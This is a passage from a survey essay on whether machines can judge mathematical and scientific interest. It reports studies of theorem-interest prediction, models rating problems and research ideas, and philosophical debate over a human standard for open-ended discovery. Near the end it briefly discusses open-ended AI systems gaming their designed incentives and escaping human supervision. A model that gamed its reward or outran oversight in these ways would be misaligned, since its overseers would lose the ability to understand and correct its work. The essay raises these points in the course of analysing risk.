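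It fits the weights to some files of the library and tests them on others. The test pairs each theorem that people singled out with each one that they didn't, and finds the share of pairs in which the singled-out theorem scores higher. Statisticians call this share the AUROC. Suppose the singled-out theorems score 9 and 5 and the others score 7, 3 and 1. Of the six pairs, only 5 and 7 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5.

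| Predictor | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| How much later theorems use it | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and language model together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

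No single feature predicts interest as well as the full set. Gangloff gives reasons to expect this. For example, ranking theorems by the length of the proof relative to the statement would put some tedious calculations above Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, which has a very short proof. Information about a result's later use does not improve the predictions once the model includes the 15 features. This is convenient for an exploring program, which has to choose before anyone has used its results.

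The language model rated each theorem from 0 to 9 for how significant working mathematicians would find it. When it also saw the proofs, on about 24,000 theorems, it did about as well as the features on main results and named theorems, and better on curated lists. Gangloff attributes this lead to knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach, survey and list as landmarks. Memory of famous statements doesn't explain the lead, because it would also have given the model a lead on named theorems. The model's performance also didn't depend on having read particular papers, since it predicted which results authors would put in their introductions slightly better for papers posted after its release.

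The comparison favours the features in one respect, because Gangloff fitted their weights to mathematicians' choices but didn't train the language model on those choices. The language model also dates from 2024, and a current one might do better.

These scores are less useful for finding the best theorems than they may appear. An AUROC of 0.783 means that a main result ranks, on average, above 78.3% of the other theorems in its subfield. In a subfield with 10,000 other theorems, about 2,170 would rank above it on average.

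### One set of weights for several communities

The people who mark main results, compile lists and name theorems might each care about different things. To find out, Gangloff fitted one set of shared weights to all three groups and measured how much of each group's predictability they kept:

share kept = (AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with the group's own weights − 0.5)

For main results, this gives (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5), or 91%. The share is 99% for curated lists and 98% for named theorems. The shared weights favour theorems that differ from earlier ones, with proofs that are long compared with their statements and rest on a deep chain of results from several subfields.

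Weights fitted separately to each subfield predicted its choices no better than weights fitted to all of them, both in Mathlib and across about 30 categories of research papers. This suggests that algebraists and probability theorists, for example, want similar things from a theorem. Individual authors differed slightly but consistently. Gangloff split each of 500 prolific authors' papers into two halves and compared the weights from each half. An author's departures from the common weights were four to six times more consistent between halves than those of random sets of papers from the same category.

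The shared weights also partly worked in two other libraries, Metamath and HOL Light, which use different logical systems. Only five features were available in all three libraries. On Metamath's version of the 100 famous theorems, Mathlib's weights scored 0.769, compared with 0.778 for weights fitted to Metamath itself. On theorems named after people in HOL Light, they scored 0.749, better than the 0.715 for HOL Light's own weights. But they scored only 0.416 on other named results in Metamath, which is worse than guessing. Many of these are elementary laws, such as the commutative law, named because people use them constantly rather than because they are deep.

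### Variants and definitions

A system that explores mathematics will produce many slightly different versions of the same theorem. Gangloff tested whether the features could distinguish the version mathematicians had kept from the others. A language model wrote dull variants of 1,467 theorems, such as special cases and weaker statements, and an automatic prover confirmed that each variant was true.

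The features, with weights refitted for this task, ranked the real theorem first in 55% of the groups, compared with 21% for guessing. Most of this advantage came from measuring how predictable a statement was from the text before it. Authors write that text to lead up to the theorem they have chosen, so it hints at the answer. Without this measure, the figure fell to 33%, about the same as the language-model judge's 34%. Even the remaining advantage seems to come from the variants' style. When Gangloff left special cases out of the fitting and then tested on them, the features ranked the special case above the real theorem 84% of the time.

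Definitions are also difficult to judge. Mathlib's contributors have marked 2,735 of its 43,306 definitions as main ones. The features scored 0.609 at identifying these, the language model 0.549 and later use 0.677. Once Gangloff knew how often a definition appeared in July 2024, the features of its form added nothing to a forecast of how often it would appear later. This helps explain why AM's task was so hard, since AM spent much of its time deciding which new concepts to develop. Gangloff suggests that an exploring program could keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by what it helps to prove.

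The study also compares theorems people had already thought worth writing down. Gangloff hasn't yet used the score to choose what a program tries to prove. A program rewarded for a high score might search for short statements with needlessly long proofs.

### How people and models rate contest problems

Gangloff's records show what mathematicians selected but not why. *A Matter of Interest*, first released in November 2025, asked 63 online participants, all with some university mathematics, to rate problems from a set of 18 for interest and difficulty on scales from 0 to 100. Most of the problems came from American school contests or were variations on them. The researchers also put the same problems to each of 12 language models repeatedly.

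The models' average ratings agreed fairly well with people's. The squared correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78. When the researchers split the people into two random groups, the groups agreed at 0.72, so the best models matched the average person about as well as people matched each other. The uncertainty is large, though, because there were so few problems.

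A model can match people's average rating more easily than the spread of their ratings. Suppose three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80, and a model rates it 50 three times. The averages match, but two of the model's ratings would have to move by 30 points to match the people's, an average of 20 points per rating. By this measure, two random groups of people were 9.5 points apart, and most of the models were between 15 and 22 points away from people. The closest model, at 12.4, was a small one from Mistral. Combining three Mistral models with OpenAI's o3 reduced the distance to about 9. Asking one model twenty times is therefore a poor substitute for asking twenty people, but a mixture of models may do better.

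Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also gave interest ratings that closely matched difficulty, with a squared correlation of at least 0.9. The average for individual people was 0.47, so people find some hard problems dull and some easy ones interesting.

To study why people find mathematics interesting, the researchers asked 48 participants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how important various qualities were, such as a simple and elegant statement. Their answers ranged from "not important" to "very important" for every quality. Most models gave only one or two different answers about each quality in 50 attempts, and only two of the Mistral models came close to the human pattern.

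Agreement was even weaker on problems the models had written. After the researchers removed the faulty ones, people found the rest reasonably interesting, with average ratings of about 60. But even the model that best predicted these ratings had a squared correlation with them of only about 0.11, which could be due to chance.

### Whether agreement makes interest objective

Gangloff distinguishes shared interest from objective interest. Mathematicians may agree because some theorems really are more interesting, or because they had similar teachers and read the same books. Gangloff's approach is to test a standard of interest in more and more communities, and to call it more objective the more communities it holds in.

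By this test, the result from Metamath and HOL Light is encouraging, but the communities behind the libraries are less independent than the libraries themselves. All three work from the same list of 100 famous theorems, and mathematicians had named Sylow's theorems long before anyone put them into a computer. The transfer shows that the features of famous theorems carry over to another logical system, but it's much weaker evidence that separate communities would choose the same theorems.

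There is a good argument that some of the standard is objective. No mathematician or machine has unlimited time, so any of them should value a result that makes many others easier to reach. But how often later theorems use a result was a poor predictor of whether people single it out. A defender could reply that use counts mostly measure convenience, because a minor lemma may appear in hundreds of proofs. The defender could add that a better measure of usefulness would predict people's choices better, though nobody has yet shown this.

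The Olympiad contestants' answers are a reason to doubt that one standard of interestingness covers all of mathematics. One of their most common reasons for finding a problem interesting was that its solution needed no sophisticated theorems, whereas the weights from Mathlib favour proofs that depend on a long chain of earlier results. Both preferences make sense, since contestants want problems they can solve with ingenuity and a few basic tools, while library contributors build on existing results.

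Better evidence would come from a judge that learned mathematics without human textbooks, lists or names and still picked out the same results. AM started from set theory and arrived at primes, but a mathematically trained person wrote its heuristics. FERMAT's measure was learned from a textbook, and language models learn from what mathematicians write. The evidence so far therefore suggests that many mathematicians share a standard, which is enough for a program meant to help them, but it can't show whether mathematicians with a different history would share it.

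## Whether language models share researchers' judgement of what is worth pursuing

Research taste is the judgement of which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. Researchers need it to choose a project because they have to decide before anyone knows whether the idea will work, whereas mathematicians who mark a theorem as a main result already have its proof. Researchers also use it both to judge other people's ideas and to propose their own. A model could be better at one than the other, just as a good film critic may be unable to make a good film.

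### Learning from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to predict which of two papers other researchers would cite more. They formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers posted online through 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. Each model read both papers' titles, abstracts and dates, wrote out its reasoning, and picked the paper it predicted had more citations. It received a reward of 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one.

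The model answers each question several times, and the training procedure compares the answers with each other:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one answer in four is correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training then makes the reasoning behind the correct answer more likely and the other reasoning less likely, without anyone telling the model what makes a paper important.

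The researchers tested each pair in both orders and counted it only if the model was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. These are the results for a version of the open model Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts:

| What the model predicted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
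| Review scores at a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the main test without this training, so a strong general model already has much of the ability that training on citations can provide. A version of Qwen3 trained only on computer science papers also improved in mathematics and physics, which suggests that some of what it learned applies across fields.

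Trehan and Chopra (2026) argue in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* that citations reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories more than the quality of the research. Tong and colleagues tested for this on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same academic. Training still raised accuracy by at least eight points, so visibility can't explain the whole gain. *TastyBench*, an early report on a similar project, had found that leading models were bad at predicting how quickly papers gather citations, and also suggested that citations might be a poor proxy for taste.

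Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers attract few citations at first and become influential much later. These are often the stepping stones that an open-ended system most needs to keep, but a judge trained on early citations may learn to reject them. The training data also leaves out projects that people turned down or never finished. Because a finished paper's abstract usually reports how the work turned out, the model is judging results as well as ideas.

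### Judging ideas before the results are in

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) asked models to predict which of two methods had scored higher on a particular benchmark, without showing them the results. They collected 11,488 pairs of methods, mostly for processing language. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters got 77.1% right, against 61.1% for GPT-5. On benchmarks from other fields, such as speech synthesis, the trained model got 45.7% right and GPT-5 46.0%. Both models did worse on these benchmarks, but the trained model also lost its lead, so much of its advantage was probably knowledge of one field.

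Experienced researchers' preferences seem harder to predict. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), researchers compared AI safety proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs and uses only judgements the researchers felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement on these pairs at 77%, while Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60%.

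Models also have trouble choosing among their own ideas, as The AI Scientist did when it approved nearly everything it proposed. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six leading models seven recent papers and asked them to propose and rank small follow-up experiments. A separate program attempted every experiment, and three AI auditors judged the results. Of 415 experiments, the auditors found 194 sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper and weren't obvious. The models' top-ranked experiments matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would, but Kanke could not show that this ranking did better than taking the first experiment the model wrote down.

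Models do much better when someone gives them a problem and a way to score their progress. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models and human experts worked on the same eight machine learning problems. They decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, while a separate AI wrote all the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one processor. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the time needed to reach the same score:

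compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it would need about 17 hours to match what an expert achieved in 40. The uncertainty runs from 1.15 to 4.37, but the model is ahead even at the low end, and the comparison used the best expert attempt on each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn include picking interesting problems in their definition of research taste, but they don't test that ability, and they chose problems that give quick feedback. Their result is strong evidence that models can choose good experiments, at least when someone else has chosen the problem.

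### Choosing a direction

Trehan and Chopra tested a choice that comes earlier in research. They summarised the goals and results of 19 machine learning papers and asked models which of two directions each project should take next. The paper's authors had recommended one direction, and the other came from a similar paper. Trehan and Chopra gave each of the 80 pairs to eight models in both orders.

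The models chose the authors' direction in both orders for 45% to 67.5% of pairs, depending on the model, compared with 25% for random guessing. They chose the other direction both times for 15% to 36% of pairs. For the remaining pairs, the model's answer changed when the order changed.

Ten people also judged some of the pairs, and 61% of their 95 choices agreed with the authors. They saw each pair in only one order, while the models saw both, so it is fairer to count each model's two answers separately. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the model that agreed with the authors most, chose their direction both times for 67.5% of pairs and once for another 17.5%, so about 76% of its answers matched theirs. The comparison is rough because the people saw only 23 of the 80 pairs, but it gives no sign that the best models are worse than people at this task.

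The models often disagreed with the authors on the same pairs. For 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four models consistently preferred the direction the authors had not chosen. One paper had found a more efficient way to adapt a language model, and its authors wanted to build the method into existing software. GPT-5.2 Pro dismissed this as engineering and preferred to test how widely the method worked. In several other disagreements, a model also chose a test of scale or generality over a practical application.

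Trehan and Chopra don't count these disagreements as errors, because the direction the models chose might have been better. But most of the disagreements persisted when the models were asked to predict what the authors would choose, so the models don't seem to have identified the authors' choice and then picked a different one.

### Proposing what researchers went on to do

It is harder to test whether models can propose good ideas, because they aren't given a list of options that contains one. In *Advice for young researchers* (2026), Julian Togelius, who works on open-endedness, describes asking an AI agent for both the idea and the finished paper. He says the typical result is "a fairly solid but also quite boring paper" that makes a little progress on a minor problem.

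Tong and colleagues used their citation judge to train a second model to propose better follow-up ideas to a paper. The model wrote several ideas for each paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Three other language models preferred the trained model's idea to the untrained model's for 81.5% of the test papers. The evaluation relied mainly on AI judges, and nobody carried out the ideas, so the model may only have learned to write what other language models prefer.

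*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared research proposals written by language-model agents with papers that people later released in the same areas. The researchers gave agents built on six language models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. The agents searched it and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. Some agents chose their own direction, some received a topic, some saw a map of the field, and some received a topic and could read earlier agents' proposals. The human papers numbered 11,566 and came out between January and August 2026.

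Their first measure compares the sources that a proposal and a paper cite:

overlap = sources cited by both / sources cited by either

If a proposal cites 10 sources, a paper cites 20, and they share 5, the overlap is 5/25, or 0.2. The program finds the closest paper for each proposal and averages these overlaps to get A. It then finds the closest proposal for each paper and averages those to get B. The final score is

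citation match = 2AB / (A + B)

The score is lower when all the agents work in one small part of a field. If every proposal resembles some paper but most papers resemble no proposal, A might be 0.3 and B 0.05, giving a score of only 0.09.

The second measure compares ideas. A language model summarises each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model compares each human paper with the five most similar proposals and decides, heading by heading, whether any of them matches. Unusual matches count for more:

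weight = −log₂(share of human papers that match another human paper under this heading)

Among human papers on machine learning systems, 28% match another on the problem and 4% on the approach. Rarer matches get more weight, so an agent gets much more credit for finding the same approach as a human paper (a weight of about 4.6) than for noticing the same problem (about 1.8). The final score is the weighted share of headings matched.

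People don't score highly on these measures either. When Zhong and colleagues compared the 2026 papers with each other, the papers scored 16% to 21% on citations and 11% to 14% on ideas, depending on the area. The agents reached about 26% of this human level on citations and 18% on ideas. The following figures show how often human papers in machine learning systems had a match under four of the headings, for agents that received a topic:

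| Compared with | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other human papers | 28.3% | 42.6% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Proposals by Llama 4 Scout | 10.0% | 20.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.8% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

The agents found the same problems much more often than the same solutions. For example, some language models consist of many specialised parts, called experts, and fetching the ones they need from memory is slow. A 2026 paper describes training the model to reuse recently fetched experts. One agent noticed the same problem but proposed predicting which experts would be needed and fetching them early, without changing the model. That might be a good idea, but it counts as not matching the paper's approach.

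The human level may also be an unfair standard. People writing in August 2026 could respond to papers and events from earlier that year, while the agents' library contained nothing after December 2025. Four of the six models may have seen some 2026 papers in training, but these four matched fewer human ideas than the two older models. A group of researchers writing proposals from the same library would have been a better comparison. None of the six models is among the strongest now available, so newer ones might do better.

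The scores also don't rank the models by the quality of their proposals. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings by far. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest ratings and some of the lowest matching scores. This may be because vague proposals are easier to match than precise ones.

### More proposals, similar ideas

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the agents just needed more attempts. Their standard populations had 300 proposals each, while the human reference for each area had between 1,136 and 5,188 papers. For two models, they enlarged the populations by a factor of 3.8 to 17 to equal the number of papers. Both matching scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level.

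More attempts help less if they produce similar ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 language models 100 requests that each had many good answers, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

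Some of this similarity arises because the answers address the same question. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with clearly different ideas also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than it appears from the original figures. It is also hard to say how much of the repetition is unusual without human answers to the same requests.

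*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared models with people by giving three creativity tests to 102 people and to models from seven developers. One test asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, such as a fork. The average distance between two people's answers was 0.74, compared with 0.46 between two models' answers, where zero means no difference. The models' individual answers were about as original as people's, so the lack of variety appeared only when the researchers compared the models' answers with each other. Telling the models to be bold and promising them $200 for the highest score raised the distance between their answers to 0.58. The models were from 2024, and finding uses for a fork is very different from planning research. But *IDEAFix* (2026) also found that prompts could make individual ideas more novel while different models continued to propose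 similar solutions.

Giving agents different directions makes their research proposals much less repetitive, as the 1,000 personas did for images in the Picbreeder experiment. Zhong and colleagues measured variety as the share of each proposal that had no match among its closest neighbours. For proposals on machine learning systems, the model K2 Horizon scored 49% when its agents chose their own directions. It scored 85%, the same as the human papers, when they received topics and could read earlier proposals. But its idea match rose only from 0.9% to 1.3%, compared with 13.6% for the human papers. Lack of variety therefore can't be the only reason the agents missed what people went on to do.

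### Whether unmatched proposals are worse or only different

*IdeaTaste* uses human papers as the standard, so an agent with better taste than everyone in its field would score low for proposing things that nobody else was doing. Zhong and colleagues reply that they are measuring agreement with a community's choices, which doesn't by itself show whose ideas are better. To find out whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, they asked 11 experienced reviewers to assess 96 proposals and 96 human papers without telling them which were which. Half of the proposals matched a human paper, and half of the papers matched a proposal. Each document received two reviews, with scores converted to a 0–100 scale.

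| Documents | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers with a matching proposal | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Proposals with a matching human paper | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| Human papers without a match | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |
| Proposals without a match | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |

Model judges would have been a poor substitute for these reviewers. Zhong and colleagues cite evidence from *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) that models rate unsound ideas as sound. *SoundnessBench* reconstructed 1,099 proposals from conference submissions.

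The reviewers judged unmatched proposals least likely to succeed, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that these are weaker directions. But proposals with and without a match both trailed human papers by 11 points in overall rating. The comparison with human papers is also hard to interpret, because reviewers read abstracts, and a finished paper's abstract usually reports that the method worked, which makes success easy to expect. Reviewers also identified 86% of the proposals as written by AI, so any who were biased against AI work could have rated them lower.

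Comparing the two groups of proposals avoids both problems, because neither group had results to report and reviewers identified both as AI equally often. Proposals without a match scored 7.6 points lower on expected success, about a third of a step on the reviewers' five-step scale. This is modest evidence that proposals unlike any human paper were worse, since each group had only 48 proposals.

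The verdict also still comes from human reviewers, who probably learned what a promising project looks like from the same literature as the 2026 authors. An unfamiliar approach might therefore seem riskier to them than it is. Their forecasts could also be wrong. Zhong and colleagues note that in earlier studies, experts initially favoured ideas from models over human ones, but the advantage shrank once researchers carried the ideas out. Researchers could at least check forecasts of success by carrying out a sample of matched and unmatched proposals and comparing the results, which they couldn't do with a general impression that an idea is interesting.

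Even that would need a large sample, because a few excellent ideas may barely change an average. One unmatched proposal was to use a method for finding topics in text to identify recurring patterns in a simulated environment. A reviewer took it for a human paper and gave it 75 out of 100. The review makes it unlikely that most of the unmatched proposals were better than what people chose to do. But if one in a hundred were, a sample of 48 would probably contain none.

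## Whether endless discovery needs a human standard

People chose, designed or trained every judge of interestingness that researchers have tested so far, so experiments can't yet settle whether discovery could continue without a human standard. Much of the debate therefore relies on argument. There are four main arguments for a human standard, and a thought experiment helps show how much each one proves.

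Suppose a machine starts from the axioms of mathematics and runs on its own for a thousand years. It checks every proof, so everything in its archive is true. It has its own standard for which theorems to keep and build on, and it has no access to human mathematics. If it keeps one theorem a minute, its archive will end up with about 526 million theorems, more than 2,000 times the number of hand-written theorems in Mathlib. A mathematician who studied 2,000 of them a year for 40 years would get through about one in 6,600.

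### People recognise what formulas miss

The reasoning behind OMNI is one argument for using human judgement. Formulas for interestingness keep failing, but people can often tell what is worth pursuing without a formula. A machine needs a criterion that works, so it should use human judgement.

*L'Invention Mathématique*, by the French mathematician Poincaré, supports the claim that people can choose well without a formula. Anyone can combine known mathematical ideas in new ways, but there are infinitely many combinations and most are of no interest, so inventing is largely a matter of choosing. Poincaré had spent two weeks trying to prove that a certain kind of function couldn't exist. One evening he drank black coffee and lay awake while ideas collided, and by morning he had established that a class of these functions did exist. Another insight came later, as he stepped onto an omnibus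 without thinking about mathematics.

Poincaré explained sudden mathematical insights by proposing that the unconscious mind combines ideas blindly, and that only combinations that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty reach awareness. The rules for this selection "are felt rather than formulated". Some of these insights turned out to be false, but the false ones would nearly always have been elegant if true. This suggests that the sense of beauty selects ideas before anyone has checked them, which is when an exploring machine would most need it.

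Poincaré also thought no machine could do this work, because nobody could build a sieve that applied such delicate rules. That doesn't follow, since a language model can learn to predict people's choices, at least roughly, without anyone writing the rules down.

The main objection to requiring a human standard is that the failure of past formulas shows only that interest is hard to define. Somebody may yet find a better formula, and evolution produced its variety without any human judge. Human judgement may also be least reliable about the discoveries furthest from what people already know. Herrmann and Schmidhuber question how well a language model could tell promising directions from dead ends in areas where people haven't developed intuitions. In the first week of the thousand-year run, human judgement would help greatly by steering the machine away from trivial results such as "1 + 1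 + 0 = 2". By the year 800, the machine might work mainly with concepts that have no human counterpart, and a mathematician's first impression of them could be of very little use.

A defender of the human standard can reply that human judgement can change. Mathematicians learn to find new subjects interesting, and they could learn to judge the machine's concepts as they appear. That is plausible while people can keep up, but they probably couldn't if the machine produced a theorem a minute. The argument is a good reason to start with human judgement, but it doesn't show that discovery would stop without it.

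### Interest needs someone to be interested

Another argument concerns what interest is:

1. There are infinitely many truths and most are trivial, so the aim of finding truths doesn't tell anyone where to look.
2. A truth is significant only because of someone's aims or curiosity.
3. A process that adds truths to a pile makes discoveries only if some of those truths are significant.
4. Endless discovery therefore needs someone whose aims or curiosity make its results significant.

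The philosopher Philip Kitcher defends the second premise in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He accepts that science finds truths about a world that exists independently of us, but argues that people's changing interests determine which truths count as significant. According to the Carnegie Council, the book compares science to maps, which reflect the interests of the societies that make them. A hiker's map and a geologist's map of the same valley can both be accurate, though they have little in common.

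Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, describes how one question can inherit its significance from another. Doctors once studied how cases of syphilis varied with climate and season, hoping for a clue to its cause. They wanted to know the cause so they could treat the disease, and they wanted to treat it because people want to be healthy. When researchers discovered the bacterium responsible, the question about climate and season lost its significance, although its answers were as true as before.

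Such a chain has to end somewhere. It may end with a practical aim, such as health, or with a question people simply want answered, such as what dinosaurs were like. Kitcher attributes interest in such questions to "natural curiosity", which depends partly on human abilities and partly on culture. Magnus points out that Kitcher leaves this notion largely unanalysed, even though much of the theory depends on it.

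Some people think certain discoveries deserve anyone's attention, but the light a discovery sheds on other problems can't establish this by itself. Those problems have to matter too, and we would then have to explain why they do. A review of Kitcher's book in American Scientist cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that an important problem is one whose solution also sheds unexpected light on other problems. But as Magnus notes, a truth that helps someone catalogue trivia isn't important for that reason. Counting the truths a discovery leads to doesn't help either, since almost any line of inquiry could lead to infinitely many.

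A different reply is that some ideas match real divisions in their subject. "Prime" seems a better concept than "prime or equal to 15", whoever is using it. Sass argues in *Veritism, Naturalness, and Epistemic Significance* that significance explains such differences better than any special value in matching those divisions. One could say, for example, that "prime" is better because it helps with more of the questions mathematicians care about. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why one concept helps with so many questions, and part of the reason must lie in the numbers themselves.

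Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that discovery needs a judge, and that judge might not be human. If curiosity depends on abilities and culture, a machine with different abilities could have different interests. *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science* (Brown, 2010) criticises Kitcher's account and proposes an alternative based on Peirce's and Dewey's theories of inquiry as problem solving. A machine can have problems, at least in a thin sense. If it spends forty years on theorems that it expected to use in later proofs, and never uses them, it has failed by its own standard.

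Someone who hoped the thousand-year archive would contain a better theory of prime numbers, and found nothing usable, could fairly call it a failure for their purposes. It could also fail by the machine's standard, perhaps because the last 900 years produced only variants of earlier results. If it met that standard throughout, and nobody else had a stake in it, it is hard to see who could call it a failure. The theorems would still be true, and still be mathematics. Similarly, Magnus argues that a researcher who kept collecting data about syphilis in the tropics after others had found the bacterium would still be doing science.

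This argument seems to work only if a standard of interest has to be a prediction that can turn out wrong. A machine whose standard was "longer than the last theorem" would predict nothing and so never fail, and it would be odd to credit it with a thousand years of discovery. The machine that expected to use its theorems meets the requirement, because it could have been wrong. With that restriction, the argument still allows many standards besides the human one, including some that people would find very dull.

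### What people should want from the machine

The case for a human standard is stronger when the question is which machine to build:

1. People build such machines to benefit people.
2. Discoveries benefit people only if they serve people's needs or curiosity, and if someone can understand them or put them to use.
3. A machine that follows its own standard may drift away from what people need and can understand.
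4. People should therefore keep a human standard in charge.

Hughes and colleagues think a superhuman system might keep finding its own output new and learnable after people no longer could, because it could remember more. People would then be unable to supervise it, since they can't give informed guidance about results they don't understand. Hughes and colleagues therefore want open-ended systems to help human observers keep up, possibly through designs meant to teach them. The system should also point out unexpected results that may be important, because nobody would know to ask for them. This might be its most useful feature when the archive holds 526 million theorems.

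Such a system is hard to steer because its designers influence it only indirectly. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish between what designers hope for, the incentives they build in, and the incentives the system's agents end up with. They illustrate this with evolution, treating it as if its purpose were to produce beneficial intelligence. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, which encouraged hunger, and hunger now leads many people to eat more than is good for them. Similarly, the designers of the mathematical machine might hope for deep theories and reward theorems that lead to many others, but they could end up with a machine that splits every result into tiny pieces so that each piece leads to the next.

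Regular inspections would help, but less than one might expect. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, define the estimated risk of a future artifact A as

risk at time t = E[h(A) | Mₜ]

where h(A) is the harm it would do, Mₜ is what the observer has learned by time t, and E is the expected value. The observer accepts an artifact if this risk is below some threshold. Inspectors might accept everything from the machine's first 50 years and still know little about the year 500, because an open-ended system keeps producing things that are harder to predict. Pure mathematics may seem harmless, but a fast way to factor large numbers would break some widely used encryption.

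Sheth and colleagues also warn that people might adapt their preferences to what machines produce. Mathematicians who grew up reading the archive might come to prefer the kind of work it contains. Their standard would still be human, but it could no longer serve as an independent check on that work.

A serious objection is that human control could prevent the discoveries people want. *Beyond Fixed Representations* suggests that open-ended AI may have to keep apparently useless concepts until later circumstances reveal their value, and a human judge might discard them. Ecoffet and colleagues compare a society in which scientists study whatever they like and share everything with one in which a central agency controls what they study and share. The controlled society would probably progress much more slowly, but the free one might spread knowledge of how to make weapons. They also note that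 much of what people value, including love and justice, depends on people pursuing more than evolution rewarded. Likewise, a machine that departed from its designers' standard might find something better.

One answer is to let the machine explore freely in isolation while people decide which results to release and apply. Sheth and colleagues accept more freedom where mistakes do little harm, as in art and games, and want more caution where harm could be severe or irreversible. Free exploration in isolation would protect many stepping stones, but people would still need to understand a result well enough to judge whether it was safe to release.

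It also leaves open the question of which people should decide. *Unacceptable Images* recounts how molecular biologists persuaded the US Congress to pay for mapping the human genome around the time physicists failed to get money for a giant particle collider. The physicists' supporters thought the knowledge was worth having for its own sake, but most politicians were not convinced.

Kitcher's answer is an imaginary procedure, which Magnus describes in three stages. Members of a community learn about each other's preferences and vote on their priorities. Experts then propose research that would serve these priorities, and the community votes on what to pursue. Finally, the community decides how to share and apply the results. Nobody has to hold these meetings, but research should match the decisions they would have produced. Magnus concludes that even this ideal wouldn't give basic research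 a precise agenda. The American Scientist review goes further, saying that choosing important problems takes good taste and that "Democracy has nothing to do with it."

These views can be combined. A public vote could decide how much of the machine's time should go to mathematics useful in medicine, but it would be a poor way to choose the next lemma. People therefore have good reasons to use a human standard when they set the machine's purpose and decide how to use its results. Those are reasons not to leave the machine alone for a thousand years, but they don't imply that it would run out of discoveries if left alone.

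### Whether other minds would choose the same ideas

The last argument suggests that the human standard may not be peculiar to humans:

1. Every learner has limited time and memory.
2. A learner with these limits does better if it values ideas that it can reuse and that shorten the description of many other things.
3. Which ideas do this depends mostly on the subject being studied, and much less on the learner.
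4. Capable learners will therefore come to value many of the same ideas.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that general intelligences, human or artificial, may eventually share a conception of interestingness, although they don't assume today's language models are close to it. If they are right, the human standard could be one route to a general standard, and people would recognise much of what was in an open-ended system's archive. *What makes a theorem interesting?* lists several recent works that characterise mathematical interest through compression.

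A standard result about compression gives the third premise some support. Let K₁(x) and K₂(x) be the lengths of the shortest programs that print a string x in two general-purpose programming languages. Then, for every string,

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c

where c depends on the languages but not on the string. This is because a program written in one language will run in the other if someone attaches a translator. Suppose the translator takes 1,000 bits in either direction. A pattern that saves a million bits in one language then saves at least 999,000 in the other, but a pattern that saves 500 bits in one may save nothing in the other. Very different learners could therefore agree about the largest patterns and disagree about many smaller ones. Even this much agreement isn't certain, because the result concerns the shortest possible programs, which real learners often fail to find.

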